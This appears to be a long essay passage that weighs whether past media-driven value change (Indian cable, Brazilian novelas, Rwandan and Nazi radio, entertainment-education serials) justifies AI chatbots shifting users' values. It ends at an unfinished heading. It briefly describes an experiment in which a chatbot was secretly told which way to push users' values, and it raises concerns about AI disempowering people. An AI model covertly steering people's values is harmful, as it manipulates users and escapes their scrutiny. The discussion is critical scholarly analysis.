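The strength of this argument depends on what the medium shows. The small families in Globo's novelas were new to a viewer in 1975 whose neighbors all had six children. Her granddaughter, who sees small families both on the screen and in the street, might need a different program to widen the range of lives she considers. Khader's definition also refers to better conditions, and a serial only depicts them. A wife who has learned to resent her beatings but has no money and nowhere to go may be more miserable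 than before, at least for a time, and anyone who judges by results has to count that misery too.

### When the judges have changed too

The most serious objection to all this concerns the people who deliver the verdict.

1. To call a value change progress, we need values to judge it by.
2. The people who call this change progress hold the values that it spread, often because similar influences shaped them or their parents.
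3. If the change had gone the other way, they would hold the opposite values and would call that progress.
4. So they would approve whichever way it had gone.
5. Approval that would have come either way is no evidence that the change was good. It shows only that the change succeeded.

Anderson (2013), in *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, raises the same difficulty about slavery. During the nineteenth century, the belief that everyone has a right not to be enslaved became a nearly worldwide consensus, and most people today call that change moral learning. But they hold the belief themselves, so she asks how they can know that the change was learning.

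The objection means that finding that everyone now agrees with the new values is no longer reassuring. The values could still be right, since a person can get a true belief from a soap opera. This is a practical problem with AI because a chatbot that made people in a region more servile might also make them grateful for its influence, and a survey would then show that they were highly satisfied.

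Defenders of the outcome standard can reply that some standards stay the same while others change. The average woman in the Indian sample rejected beating in most situations, so satellite television can hardly have introduced disapproval of it. When women stopped accepting it for bad cooking, they extended a rule that many of them already had. Even a man who beats his wife to punish her relies on the beating being bad for her. He may say that discipline holds families together. Evidence could test whether beating has that effect, but it cannot settle how much obedience is worth. The reply is therefore strong on wife-beating. It helps much less with family size, where both sides value children, health and company in old age but rank them differently.

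Another reply is that the people whose values changed should judge the change, once they know how it happened. Suppose a Brazilian mother of two learns that the heroines of novelas had so few children partly because the writers could not handle a bigger cast. If she had taken the novelas as a guide to how successful people live, she now has a reason to think again. If she still says that two children suit her, her approval counts for more than it did before she knew. However, she is still judging by her present values, and learning how they changed does not restore her earlier ones.

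Talking it over with others helps somewhat. Khader and Kitcher both want deliberation to include the people concerned, which in a village would mean hearing from a mother-in-law whom the serials didn't persuade. Khader admits that even then some people will not prefer flourishing, and she regards them as the difficult cases for her theory. The same villagers might also have reached the opposite conclusion ten years earlier. Informed endorsement is a good test for tricks and false beliefs, but it can't show by itself that a change was progress.

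The most direct reply to step 3 concerns people who have lived both ways. They are often more willing to move in one direction than the other, which we wouldn't expect if people simply approved of whatever had influenced them last. John Stuart Mill used a similar test to rank pleasures, asking which of two a person prefers after experiencing both. The freed people in Anderson's cases had experienced slavery, and they pressed for more freedom. It is very unlikely that many women who had lived both with and without beatings would want the beatings back, although neither the Indian nor the Brazilian researchers asked about this.

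This argument requires people to have lived both ways, and watching one of them on television is not enough. We also have to ask whose preference counts, since a husband who has known both might prefer the one in which his wife obeyed him. And people sometimes stay with a change only because they cannot undo it. A woman of fifty with two children may wish she had had five, but she can't act on the wish. Opinion about low fertility has also shifted, now that many governments worry about shrinking populations.

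The favorable judgment of the change in attitudes toward wife-beating survives the objection, because it rests on a harm that people recognized before the change and that those who escape it have little reason to want back. None of the replies supports the shift to smaller families nearly as well. The parity argument can therefore rely on the favorable judgment in the Indian case, if the effect there was real, but not in the Brazilian one.

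### Deciding which results are better

The outcome standard includes no presumption against influence by AI. If chatbots leave the wives in a region safer and freer to run their own lives, the change is progress by this standard, and people who dislike the idea of machines shaping values would have to point to some harm. They may be able to point to disempowerment. If residents lose their say over local institutions during the same years, that harm counts against the chatbots.

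This view requires somebody to decide which results are better. In Teng and colleagues' experiment, a person chose which way the chatbot would push. Brazilian scriptwriters could show smaller families on screen without any theory of how many children people should want. A company that knows its system shifts users' values, and knows how to change the direction, is making a choice even if it leaves the system as it is. It could let a government or the users decide, but they would also judge by values that something had shaped.

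Some of the philosophers' ideas would narrow the choice. Following Nussbaum, a developer could ask whether a system makes its users able to do more, without taking a side on how they use that ability. Buchanan and Powell are wary of fixed accounts of progress because people can be wrong about morality. That is a reason not to build one generation's full list of good outcomes into a system that millions consult. Anderson's history suggests giving those people a real chance to dispute the terms. A cautious developer might work firmly against injuries that nearly everyone already recognizes, and stay out of the question of how many children to have. Even that is not neutral, because a chatbot that doesn't discuss family size leaves a young wife to rely on her in-laws' advice.

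Some results also take decades to appear. Trials with volunteers who know what is being tested, as Kitcher requires, could catch some bad effects before a system reaches a whole region. A two-year trial could show whether wives are safer, but not whether they will be glad at sixty to have had two children.

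## The view that earlier media changes do not deserve their good name

A Brazilian woman who had her second and last child in 1985, at 25, is now about 66. Official opinion about families like hers has changed in her lifetime. In the 1970s and 1980s many governments and aid agencies feared that populations would outgrow food, schools and jobs, and counted falling birth rates as a success. In 1983 the United Nations gave its first Population Award to Indira Gandhi, whose government had sterilized millions of Indians in the 1970s, many of them under pressure, and to Qian Xinzhong, the minister in charge of China's one-child policy. China now pays parents a yearly allowance for each child under three.

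Without migration, a population needs about 2.1 children per woman to keep its size. Brazil's 2022 census found 1.55, and the national statistics office expects the population to start shrinking in the early 2040s. India's official rate for 2023 was 1.9, and in Tamil Nadu, the state on which many of the cable results depend, it was 1.3. A Brazilian government today would be very unlikely to praise a television network for making families smaller. Globo would not deserve much of the blame either, since its signal accounted for only a small part of the earlier decline.

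People have always praised smaller families for several reasons. One was that a woman with two children has more control over her life than a woman with six, and that reason is as good as ever. Another was that the country had too many people. That reason depended on circumstances that have since changed, but the preference for small families has remained. The same preference that relieved crowded schools in 1980 may leave too few workers for each pensioner in 2050.

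This is awkward for the parity argument, which applies the verdict on an old medium to a new one regardless of when people reached that verdict. In 1983, someone using the argument to judge a new medium that lowered births would have called the result progress. Someone using it today might well conclude the opposite. Today's regret about lower births could also come to look mistaken if machines end up doing the work the missing children would have done. It seems safer to start from the reasons for an old verdict and check whether they still hold than to carry over the verdict itself.

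### Cultural drift

Robin Hanson thinks low fertility is a symptom of a much larger problem. In *Our Big Oops* he starts from the idea that humanity owes its success to cultural evolution, in which people copy one another's behavior and groups with useful customs outlast groups with harmful ones. This works only if there are enough different cultures, if bad customs seriously harm the cultures that have them, and if neither the surroundings nor the customs change too fast. Hanson compares a culture that doesn't meet these conditions to someone driving too fast along a winding road he can barely see, who will eventually leave the road however good his intentions.

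In *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, an interview by Ivan, Hanson contrasts 1700 with the present. Most people then lived in peasant communities of about a thousand, each with its own customs and close to starvation. If a community adopted a harmful marriage custom, war or famine soon destroyed it and its neighbors absorbed what was left. The world economy took about a thousand years to double, so customs had time to adjust. It now doubles in less than twenty years. Governments have merged the villages into a few hundred nations, whose elites increasingly share one culture, and wealth and peace let a culture with harmful customs survive for a long time.

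People have also begun to change their customs on purpose. Hanson dates this to about 1900, when high schools started to bring teenagers together and youth movements set out to reform society. He concludes from surveys he ran that the young win at least three quarters of their conflicts with the old. He complains that activists choose changes based on moral enthusiasm and status, which have little to do with what a society needs to last, but he doesn't object to deliberate change itself.

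Hanson thinks technology and business practice escape the problem because one firm can try something new and others can copy it if it works. A young couple can't decide on their own the age at which people marry or which careers earn respect. Only competition between whole cultures tests norms like these. He cites biology, where fragmented habitats such as coral reefs and rainforests have contributed more than large ones to the life that exists today. He also cites industries with many small firms, which innovate more than concentrated ones. These are analogies, and cultures have much vaguer borders than firms or species.

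Television fits the theory easily. A network that shows the same few families to thousands of towns makes those towns less varied, and a scriptwriter who keeps the cast small isn't responding to a need for fewer children. So the novelas would be a minor case of drift even if every viewer were happy with the result.

Hanson forecasts that population will peak and decline, innovation will slow to a halt, and insular religious groups with many children will inherit the world. He notes that the Amish number about 400,000 and double every twenty years. At that rate there would be about 410 million after two centuries and 13 billion after three, which shows how much the forecast depends on the trend continuing uninterrupted.

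### Adaptive does not mean good

For Hanson, a custom is adaptive if the people who follow it tend to survive and spread. Marrying girls off at fourteen could pass that test. He considers the cultural evolution of villages in 1700 healthy, but the villagers were hungry and few people would choose to live there. A reader of his *Abstraction Worsens Drift* asks whether we would be better off if our culture had been frozen in 1500.

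Hanson answers that lineages that fail to reproduce disappear, so anyone with long-term aims needs to be adaptive first. That is a fair point about extinction, but it doesn't establish how much decline is too much. Values also pass between unrelated people. A society can abandon slavery without the slaveholders dying out, and the children of devout parents often leave the faith. The interviewer in *Considerations on Cultural Drift* observes that many of his most open-minded friends have recent ancestors in insular groups with large families.

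*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view drift is a problem. If the Amish replace liberal societies, selection is working as it should. Everything Hanson fears losing, such as open inquiry and liberal institutions, is something the present culture happens to value. Hanson replied in the comments that this was the idea. He said that Romans who liked their culture should have wanted to stop the Christians from replacing it, and that looking at culture from outside only helps people notice the threat.

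In the interview, Hanson lists democracy and gender equality among the things at risk, and both spread widely during the period when he thinks culture was drifting. He must therefore think some of the drift was good by a standard other than survival. That leaves him no general reason to deny that television's effect on attitudes to wife-beating was good too.

Fertility is also nearly Hanson's only evidence. He mentions mental illness, drug addiction and excessive regulation, but he calls fertility the most plausible case, and his critic thinks Hanson could express the entire worry as one about births, without any theory of cultural evolution. The prediction that innovation will stop comes from economic models in which new ideas depend on the number of people. Charles Jones, who built one of them, says that his results are not a forecast. Robert Boyd, a leading scholar of cultural evolution,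 expects scientific institutions to make progress less dependent on population. Hanson thinks Boyd doesn't know the relevant economics. He grants that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going, but doubts that it will arrive in time. That doubt is less plausible now that AI does a growing share of research.

The argument supports only a more modest claim, that people's approval of a value is a poor guide to whether a society can live with it for long. People adopt a value because it looks attractive on a screen or among their friends, and the harm may fall on other people decades later.

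### Radio and film that spread hatred

The use of radio in the Rwandan genocide is a simpler reason to doubt the good name of earlier media, and it doesn't depend on any theory about the long run. In 1993 Hutu extremists set up a station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), which mixed pop music and talk shows with abuse of the Tutsi minority. Its presenters called for extermination during the genocide of April to July 1994, in which at least 500,000 Tutsis died.

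Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used Rwanda's hills to estimate how much of the violence the station caused. A hilltop can block the signal to one village while people in the next hear every word. He predicted reception in 1,065 of the country's 1,513 villages with mapping software, and counted the people whom local courts later prosecuted for violent crimes during the genocide. His equation has this form:

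log(people prosecuted in a village) = β × (share of the village with reception) + controls + effect of the commune + error

Yanagizawa-Drott compares nearby villages within the same commune, the next larger district, and controls for factors including altitude and distance from the transmitter. Participation in the violence was 12 to 13 percent higher where RTLM reception was one standard deviation better, which meant that it covered about 23 percent more of the village's area. Reception of another station, which did not call for genocide, made no difference. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators to RTLM, a tenth of the total. Much of the effect was indirect. Reception in a village added about 6,000 people to the militia violence, while reception in neighboring villages added about 16,000.

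In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, the political scientist Scott Straus doubts that radio was a main cause of the genocide. In a survey of 210 convicted perpetrators, 85 percent of those who answered the question said that radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as the most important reason. Most said that officials, local notables or groups of violent men had recruited them in person. Convicted killers are not reliable witnesses, but blaming the radio would have been a convenient excuse, so their denials are more believable. The surviving recordings also become more extreme after mid-May, when most of the victims were already dead. Straus concludes that the effect was real but marginal, and he repeated his doubts in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), five years after Yanagizawa-Drott's article.

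The two findings are compatible. If radio caused one tenth of the participation, the other nine tenths had other causes. And a farmer whom a militia leader recruited at a bar would sincerely say that radio had nothing to do with his joining, even if the broadcasts had influenced the leader.

The reception map is open to question. Yanagizawa-Drott places a 1,000-watt transmitter on Mount Muhe in the northwest and a 100-watt one in the capital, Kigali, but according to court testimony that Straus cites, the Kigali transmitter was the stronger. Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, adds that people in the region carried radios to the fields and listened at their neighbors' houses, so reception at home is a poor guide to what they heard. He found that knowing a village's reception did not improve predictions of how many of its people took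 part. These problems lower confidence in the figure of 51,000 but do not refute it. Random errors in measuring who listened would usually hide an effect rather than create one, and even if radio caused a tenth of the violence, knowing a single village's reception might do little to improve predictions for that village.

Germany allows a clearer comparison, because the content of its radio programs changed completely within a few years. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared election results in places with better and worse access to radio. From 1929 the government broadcast political news that favored it and kept the Nazis off the air. During this period the Nazis gained fewer votes where people could listen. By this estimate, they would have won 22.3 percent of the vote in September 1930 without radio, instead of 18.2. In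 January 1933 Hitler became chancellor and took control of broadcasting. At the election five weeks later, radio added 2.9 percentage points to his party's vote, which reached 43.9 percent. Some historians think that propaganda added little to the other causes of the Nazis' rise, and an effect of this size gives that view some support.

After the dictatorship was secure, radio increased the number of Jews deported, mostly because ordinary Germans had denounced them, and the number of anti-Semitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. The effect was strongest in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, which the researchers traced back to massacres during the Black Death. Where hostility to Jews had historically been low, radio reduced both.

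That reversal helps with a question the Rwandan study leaves open. RTLM also told listeners that killers would go unpunished and that Hutus who refused to join in would count as enemies. Some men may therefore have killed because it had become safe, or because refusing was dangerous, without changing their minds about what was right. If German radio had only signaled what was allowed, it could hardly have made denunciations rarer anywhere. As Adena and colleagues argue, at least part of the effect must have come from changing people's minds, in one direction or the other.

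D. W. Griffith's American film *The Birth of a Nation* (1915) seems to have had the most durable effect. It portrayed the Ku Klux Klan as heroes and toured the country for five years, reaching different counties at different times. In a 2023 study of the tour, the economist Desmond Ang found that lynchings and race riots rose about fivefold in the month after the film arrived. Distributors may have favored towns that already sympathized with the Klan, so Ang used the locations of theaters that predated the film to estimate its longer-term effects. Counties on the tour had more support for the Klan in the 1920s, and they still have more hate crimes and hate groups a century later. Towns with early theaters may have differed from others in ways that also helped the Klan, so the century-long result is less certain than the sudden rise in violence.

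### Which cases make the list

Studies of hatred used much the same methods as studies of novelas, but they give a very different impression of what mass media do to people. Media-driven value change seems benign only if we look at the gender studies alone. Danning lists several further cases. Croatian villages with good reception of Serbian radio gave more support to extreme nationalists. BBC broadcasts affected the level of resistance activity in Italy late in the Second World War. The availability of West German television had no detectable link with protests in East Germany.

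The bad cases are a selected sample too. Scholars studied RTLM because there had been a genocide, just as others studied soap operas because birth rates had fallen. Nobody has studied a random sample of broadcasts, and the typical effect may be something mundane, such as wanting a bigger kitchen. So the evidence can't show whether good or bad changes are more common. The parity argument is only that some earlier changes were progress, and this selection problem doesn't undermine it. But the evidence gives no reason to expect the next medium to do good.

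A reader of Nora Ammann's work on value malleability and AI objected that powerful actors had caused a lot of past value change for their own selfish ends. One example was jingoism, which leaders stir up when they want power. The reader also suspected that employers had led people to value a successful career more than the money or enjoyment would explain.

Ammann agreed, answering that nobody escapes the ideology of their own time and place, and that the best hope is to find processes that sometimes let people reach its limits and move past them. She added that we can't judge the legitimacy of value change from a neutral position, because past changes have already affected both what we value and what we can know. Her answer applies to critics of the media as much as to admirers.

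### What local cultures lose

The anthropologist Jerome Barkow defends local values against distant media, arguing that children learn by copying the high-status people around them and that useful knowledge dies out when they copy distant athletes and entertainers instead. In Cato Unbound (2016), he recalls that the Migili, a people he studied in Nigeria, had gone from an integrated community to one with much less cooperation and cohesion. He admits that he should have asked at the time whom people respected and were learning from, so the example illustrates his theory but does not test it.

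In his Cato Unbound reply, *In Today's World, Cultural Stasis Isn't an Option*, Julian Sanchez argues that if the internet were cutting young people off from adult values, their behavior should show it. But American teenagers smoked less, drank less heavily and became pregnant less often than those in the early 1990s. Online they mostly talked to people they already knew, and many parents insisted on having their passwords. Sanchez also thinks some local norms deserve to be disrupted. A gay teenager in a small town, for example, may find support online that nobody nearby will give.

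Sanchez's figures address a slightly different question from Barkow's, which is whether distinctive local customs survive. A fall in teenage drinking is little evidence about that, because parents nearly everywhere disapprove of heavy drinking. Sanchez is more convincing when he says that the young no longer grow up in isolated communities. A boy who learns only his grandfather's trade may be badly prepared for an economy where that trade has disappeared. Hanson could accept this about trades, which he thinks adapt well, and still worry about marriage and children.

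Sanchez does not claim to be neutral about the remaining losses. Some research suggests that the internet modestly weakens inherited religious faith, and he says no one can judge this change without taking a side on religion.

He also argues that the internet's part in recruiting for the Islamic State is exaggerated. Eight young men from one district of a Norwegian town left for Syria mainly because of the example of a charismatic local soccer player. Straus found that most recruiting in Rwanda also took place face to face. These findings reduce the media's share of the blame, but they should make us equally careful about giving the media credit. If neighbors do most of the persuading in a militia, they may also do most of it when villagers change their minds about wife-beating.

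### A warning for AI

If this view is right, a company whose chatbots change people's values can't defend itself by pointing to television in India or Brazil. German radio held back the Nazi vote under one government, then added to it within weeks of a change of control. Similarly, evidence that a chatbot has made its users more tolerant shows its effect only under its present owners and instructions. New owners could keep the system and its trusting users but give it a different purpose.

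Hanson's concern about variety adds another reason for caution. Suppose people in every country ask the same few systems when to marry and how many children to have, and receive similar advice. The advice might be sensible by present standards, but if it turned out to be harmful in thirty years, there might be no community left that had lived differently to compare against. A developer could try to leave the differences between communities alone. That would be easy to defend when communities differ over the age of marriage, but much harder when one of them tolerates wife-beating.

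The bad record of earlier media does not justify keeping everyone's values as they are. If leaders and employers shaped some of those values for their own benefit, a rule against AI changing them would preserve the results. A chatbot that led its users to question a taste for war might do a great deal of good. Its makers would have to show that with evidence about the chatbot, not with the finding that people in 21 Indian villages accepted fewer excuses for wife-beating after television arrived.

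## The view that the process decides, not the result

In *The Value Change Problem*, a series of essays from 2023, Nora Ammann argues that people can acquire good values illegitimately. She borrows the word "legitimacy" from political philosophy, where it concerns how rulers get and use power. Rulers' legitimacy is separate from the quality of their laws, since a dictator may pass a good law and an elected parliament a bad one. Evidence that a chatbot had made its users less keen on war would therefore not be enough for Ammann, who would also want to know how it had done so.

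Ammann sets results aside partly because a person whose values have changed will judge the change by her new values, which is also a problem for defenders of the outcome standard. People can more easily agree on whether somebody drugged her than on whether her new values are better.

### Three people who come to love jazz

Ammann's three examples all end with someone loving jazz, a harmless taste. A man who dozed through a friend's jazz concert suspects that he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, struggles at first, and comes to love the music. A woman joins a cult that venerates jazz, and the cult uses psychological techniques and mind-altering drugs to make her love it too. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a video site's recommender system, the software that picks what each user sees, starts showing Finley videos about the joys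 of jazz. A few weeks later Finley is obsessed, reads books about jazz and goes to concerts.

According to Ammann, the man and the woman in the cult differ in how far they determined the process, and in whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. The man could have given up after any concert. The woman may have chosen to attend her first meeting, but the cult then undermined the abilities she needed to leave.

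Ammann leaves Finley's case undecided. Finley never looked for jazz, the company built its system mainly to make money, and such platforms can encourage compulsive viewing that makes it harder to stop and think. But their hold is much weaker than a cult's. It would help to know how many hours Finley watched, or whether Finley ever tried to cut down. Even then the case might remain undecided, because Finley did little to start the change but could probably have stopped it, and Ammann doesn't say which matters more.

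### Values a person does not have yet

In *1. Premise one*, Ammann (2023) cites the philosophers L. A. Paul and Agnes Callard as evidence that people's values change. Paul and Callard differ on how much a person can control that change.

Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about experiences, such as becoming a parent, that change people in ways they can't imagine beforehand. Under the standard theory of rational choice, a woman considering a first child should estimate how good each possible outcome would be for her, multiply that value by the outcome's probability, and choose the option with the highest total. She can't make these estimates because she doesn't know what it would be like to love this child. Having the child may also change how she values the outcomes. If she puts her career first now but would gladly put it second in two years, it isn't clear which ranking she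 should use. Paul suggests she can still choose rationally by asking whether she wants to find out who she would become.

Callard thinks people can do more than take the leap. *The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard, 2018) starts from a dilemma. If someone's new values follow from her old ones, she has only worked out the implications of who she already was. If they don't, the change seems to be something that happened to her. Callard's answer is aspiration. An aspirant, such as the man at the jazz concerts, works toward a value that he can so far only partly appreciate, guided by an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (Callard, 2017) distinguishes aspiration from self-cultivation, in which people acquire skills or habits that serve values they already have.

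Aspiration is a demanding ideal, and most people probably acquired most of their values in some other way. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum describe the opposite extreme, manipulation, which they define as intentional, hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. Coerced people usually know that someone has removed their acceptable alternatives, whereas manipulated people think the decision was entirely their own, as the younger gambling brother did when his friends turned cold because his wife had told them to. By this definition, the video site may not have manipulated Finley, since perhaps nobody there intended to spread a love of jazz.

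### Cable as an undecided case

Probably nobody in an Indian village paid for cable to change their views on beating. They wanted to watch serials and game shows, so they did little to determine how their values changed. This makes television more like the video site than the weeks of concerts.

The women could resist by switching off the set, comparing the rich Mumbai family on screen with families they knew, or arguing about the heroine with a mother-in-law who disapproved of her. Many unschooled women watched and kept giving the same answers. But a wife who needs permission to go to the market may not control the television. People can also only correct a change they notice, and someone who watches a serial every evening for six months may never notice that she has begun to think differently about obedience.

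Cable is therefore close to Finley's case, which is a problem for anyone who hopes the process standard will separate television from AI. If the standard requires people to set out to revise their values, or at least to know that something is changing them, it rules out cable and also the novels that made readers weep for servant girls. A looser standard, under which it's enough that nobody lies to the audience or forces them to stay, allows cable but also much of AI's influence. A woman who asks a chatbot whether a husband may hit his wife has raised the subject herself, which a viewer of a serial couldn't do. She can object to the answer, ask for the opposite case or put the phone away.

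The chatbot in Teng and colleagues' experiment would fail even a fairly lenient test, because the researchers secretly told it which way to push. A rule against secret aims would be a sensible middle position. It would prohibit a company from doing the same to its customers but allow most commercial television. It would also count against some people whom many of us admire. The Brazilian scriptwriters who worked women's emancipation into their plots under military censorship had an aim they could not announce, while a colleague who kept fictional families small to save on actors had no such aim. It would be strange to think worse of the first group for that. The rule also counts only against some uses of AI, not against AI in general.

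### The wrong of standing in the way

Ammann thinks blocking a legitimate value change can be as wrong as causing an illegitimate one. A society that systematically kept its members from exploring new ways of living would be authoritarian, even if it never tried to persuade them of anything. She appeals to freedom, both as protection from arbitrary power and as the ability to shape one's own life. Adapting John Stuart Mill's argument for free speech, she also says that because people have so often been wrong about what is valuable, they should protect their ability to change their minds. Someone who didn't know whether she would be the mother-in-law or the young wife would presumably want a village in which both could reconsider their values.

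*Ethical Considerations of Promoting Messages Through the Popular Media*, by Brown and Singhal, describes the Japanese serial *Oshin*, about a poor young woman who gets ahead by hard work. The serial was very popular in Iran. By their account, Ayatollah Khomeini suspended it when he learned that women were naming their children after the heroine and calling her a model of emancipation. By Ammann's standard, that decision would be wrong whether or not Oshin was a good model. A husband who forbids his wife to watch television at a neighbor's house does the same thing on a small scale.

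This half of the account makes it harder to use the process standard to argue for keeping chatbots away from questions of value. Ammann worries that systems serving only the preferences people have already stated may make it harder to discover new ones. She also thinks AI might be able to help people develop their values, although she considers exploitation the more immediate danger.

### Serials written to change their viewers

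Some broadcasters set out to change what people value and wrote down their methods. In *Hum Log Story*, Singhal and Rogers (1991) trace the approach to the unintended effects of *Simplemente María*, a 1969 Peruvian serial about a maid who took evening literacy classes and rose in the world with the help of a Singer sewing machine. Wherever it ran in Latin America, housewives reported that their maids wanted to learn to sew and asked for time off to attend classes. Singer's sales rose sharply.

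Miguel Sabido, a producer at the Mexican network Televisa, turned the accident into a method. According to The Communication Initiative's *Sabido Methodology*, the writers first draw up a "values grid", a list of positive and negative statements about each problem they want to address. Some characters live by the positive statements and others by the negative ones. A third group wavers and gradually adopts the positive ones, so that viewers can change along with them. The plot then rewards good characters and punishes bad ones to encourage viewers to imitate the good ones, as the Global Partnership for Education explains.

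Televisa's research institute reported that while a serial about family planning ran in 1977 and 1978, some 562,000 Mexicans visited government clinics to adopt contraception, a third more than the year before. There was no comparison group, so the serial may have caused only part of the increase. But when Sabido presented his work to media officials at Strasbourg in 1981, some of them asked what would happen if a leader like Hitler used it.

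Brown and Singhal reply that persuasion is a normal part of a free society, and that entertainment already influences people whether or not anyone plans it. Taking persuasive films and programs off the air would leave very little to watch. They find it harder to say who should decide which messages are good for society. They trust neither governments nor commercial producers, and rely instead on public debate and the accepted norms of the community. Those norms are an inadequate standard where the community accepts wife-beating. Brown and Singhal define a "prosocial" message as one that depicts what most members of a society consider desirable, so in a village where most people thought some wives deserved a slap, a serial against slapping would not count as prosocial.

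Brown and Singhal (1999), in *Entertainment-Education Media Strategies for Social Change*, still treat who decides for whom as the central dilemma. They describe an alternative in which communities produce more of the material themselves, as in Thailand, where traveling folk singers put development themes into their songs. Local production gives residents more say over the message, though those with the most say may be the ones who like things as they are.

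Ammann's criterion seems to depend more on what the audience can do than on whether it agreed beforehand. *Hum Log*, the first Indian serial on Sabido's model, does fairly well by that test. Every episode ended with a famous film actor explaining the lesson, so its purpose was hardly hidden. Viewers complained about the sermons on family planning, and after thirteen episodes the makers toned them down. Viewers sent some 400,000 letters, one of which persuaded the scriptwriter to restore a blinded policeman's sight. The writers had meant the long-suffering mother, Bhagwanti, as a warning against subservience, but many women took her as a model, and men wrote in to say that India needed more like her. Singhal and Rogers found only a small positive correlation between how much people watched and their support for women's freedom of choice, and the audience had plainly kept its own opinions.

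Deliberate influence may be less objectionable than accidental influence if it is announced. A viewer who hears the lesson stated at the end of each episode knows what she is being asked to believe and can reject it, while a viewer of an ordinary soap opera gets no such warning.

Some audiences took a public position. Singhal (2007), in *Popular Media and Social Change*, describes a poster that All India Radio received in 1996 from the village of Lutsaan, bearing the signatures and thumbprints of 184 people. They had been listening to a serial in which a bride kills herself after her husband abuses her over an inadequate dowry, and they declared their opposition to dowry. Some may have signed because their neighbors did, but they had at least heard the argument made openly. More recent producers have given audiences a way to respond. SabrangIndia's *How A TV Serial Watched By 400 Million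 Changed Gender Beliefs* describes a series whose characters include an unemployed alcoholic who beats his wife. According to IDR (2019), viewers could use an accompanying telephone service to discuss the story and send in their reactions.

### What a radio campaign changed in Burkina Faso

A campaign meant to change behavior does not necessarily change anyone's values. Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen (2026), in *Mass Media and Contraception Use*, tested a family planning campaign on local radio in rural Burkina Faso. Eight of sixteen stations, chosen at random, broadcast the campaign for two and a half years, with ten short spots a day and three one-hour phone-in shows a week. The researchers also gave radios to a random selection of women whose households had none, so they could separate the effect of owning a radio from the effect of the campaign.

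At the end, 29.5 percent of women in areas without the campaign were using modern contraception. The campaign raised use by about five percentage points where it ran. It made no difference to how many children women wanted, how far apart they wanted them, or what they thought about the roles of men and women. The clearest changes were in beliefs about the side effects of modern contraception. In areas with the campaign, 17 percent of women thought it causes sterility and 30 percent thought it causes sickness, compared with 26 and 38 percent in areas without the campaign.

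A woman who already wanted no more children may start using an implant once she learns that it won't make her sterile. Like the Indian villager who bought a fan to keep cool, she is acting on a wish she already had. The campaign had no effect on women without an unmet need for contraception at the start, as we would expect if it mainly helped people act on such wishes.

The campaign mostly corrected false beliefs, but it may also have changed one value a little. The share of women who agreed that "women should control the number of children they have" rose from 55 to 62 percent. Some of the women who came to agree may have objected earlier only because they thought contraception was dangerous. Others may have changed their minds about who should decide.

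Besides giving information, the campaign's spots told stories that built to an emotional moment of decision. Repetition also seems to have mattered, since the effect was especially large among women who were already using contraception when the campaign began, many of whom used it on and off. A purist could object to these methods, but the campaign gave women true information that served what they already wanted, and few attempts at mass persuasion have a better claim to legitimacy.

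The radios had a very different effect where there was no campaign. Women who received one there were 4.6 percentage points less likely to use contraception than women who did not, although they wanted just as many children. Among women who at the start wanted to avoid pregnancy but were not using contraception, the gap was 8.7 points. The stations had no conservative agenda, but Glennerster and colleagues suspect the effect came from debates and call-in shows, on which listeners condemned family planning and insisted that a wife needed her husband's consent. Hearing this may have pressured women to behave like their neighbors. The researchers suggest that the Indian and Brazilian results could have a similar cause, since viewers there had joined a national audience in which smaller families were normal.

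This is a conjecture, but it should worry anyone who equates a good process with open discussion. These women heard their own community argue in its own language, and apparently became less able to live by their own values. The campaign partly replaced that discussion, and the share of peak airtime given to debates and call-in shows fell from 19 to 11 percent.

### How much self-determination is enough

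Ammann calls her account provisional, and cases that fit it poorly are easy to find. An antidepressant changes people by acting on the brain rather than through reasons, yet few would object if a depressed father took one and began to care about his children again. Perhaps they would accept the change because he chose to take the drug. But the villagers chose cable and Finley chose to open the video site, and neither choice was about values. If the pills also made the father indifferent to his friends, and nobody had warned him, his consent would not obviously cover that either.

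The requirement that people be able to back out of a value change also causes problems. A new mother can't slow or reverse the change that parenthood brings, yet we don't think her love for the child is illegitimate. If Paul is right, she also couldn't have been well informed when she chose to become a parent, so we can't say that an informed choice makes up for her inability to back out.

A more precise test would be to judge whether an influence was acceptable by the values a person would have developed without it. That would protect people against a cult. In the villages that got cable television, however, it would mean judging television by the attitudes of a village without it, including all the old justifications for wife-beating.

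Childhood is a bigger difficulty for this view. Ammann imagines a child who hates violence. The child might grow up to be a pacifist, or might decide that only a strong state can keep the peace, and parents and teachers will have a large influence on which. The child can't leave home or school, so by a strict standard almost everyone's first values are illegitimate, including the belief that people should choose their values for themselves. Ammann has said she wants to test her account on parenting and education.

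The natural reply is that a good upbringing leaves a child able to question it later. That seems right, but it judges the upbringing by a result. Bina's doctoral thesis on moral progress openly considers both process and result, counting people's agency and autonomy as both a cause and an effect of progressive change. By that measure, if the Indian results hold up, cable television deserves some credit for wives gaining a say over money and visits, even though they had little part in choosing what influenced them.

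Ammann admits that her standard would sometimes rule out good changes. For example, it would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could somehow back out. She accepts this because she fears that giving up on legitimacy would lead to much worse. Her caution makes sense for the button, since whoever controlled it could use it for something else. It is less convincing for a single soap opera that protects some women from being beaten. A defender of the process standard could allow the soap opera by granting that the women's safety outweighs the viewers' complaint. But that defender would no longer think that process alone decides, and would have to explain how much good a chatbot must do to outweigh a similar complaint.

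## The view that AI differs in kind, and the case that it differs only in degree

In India, Brazil and Rwanda, broadcasters depended on people to spread new values. Writers invented the heroines with small families, managers chose which serials to broadcast, and viewers named babies after the characters. The hatred on Rwandan radio needed presenters willing to read it out. Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment*, think this dependence on people protected humanity, though nobody planned it that way. If AI ends the dependence, the record of earlier media becomes a poor guide to judging AI, whether we look at its results or its methods.

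### Ideas and their hosts

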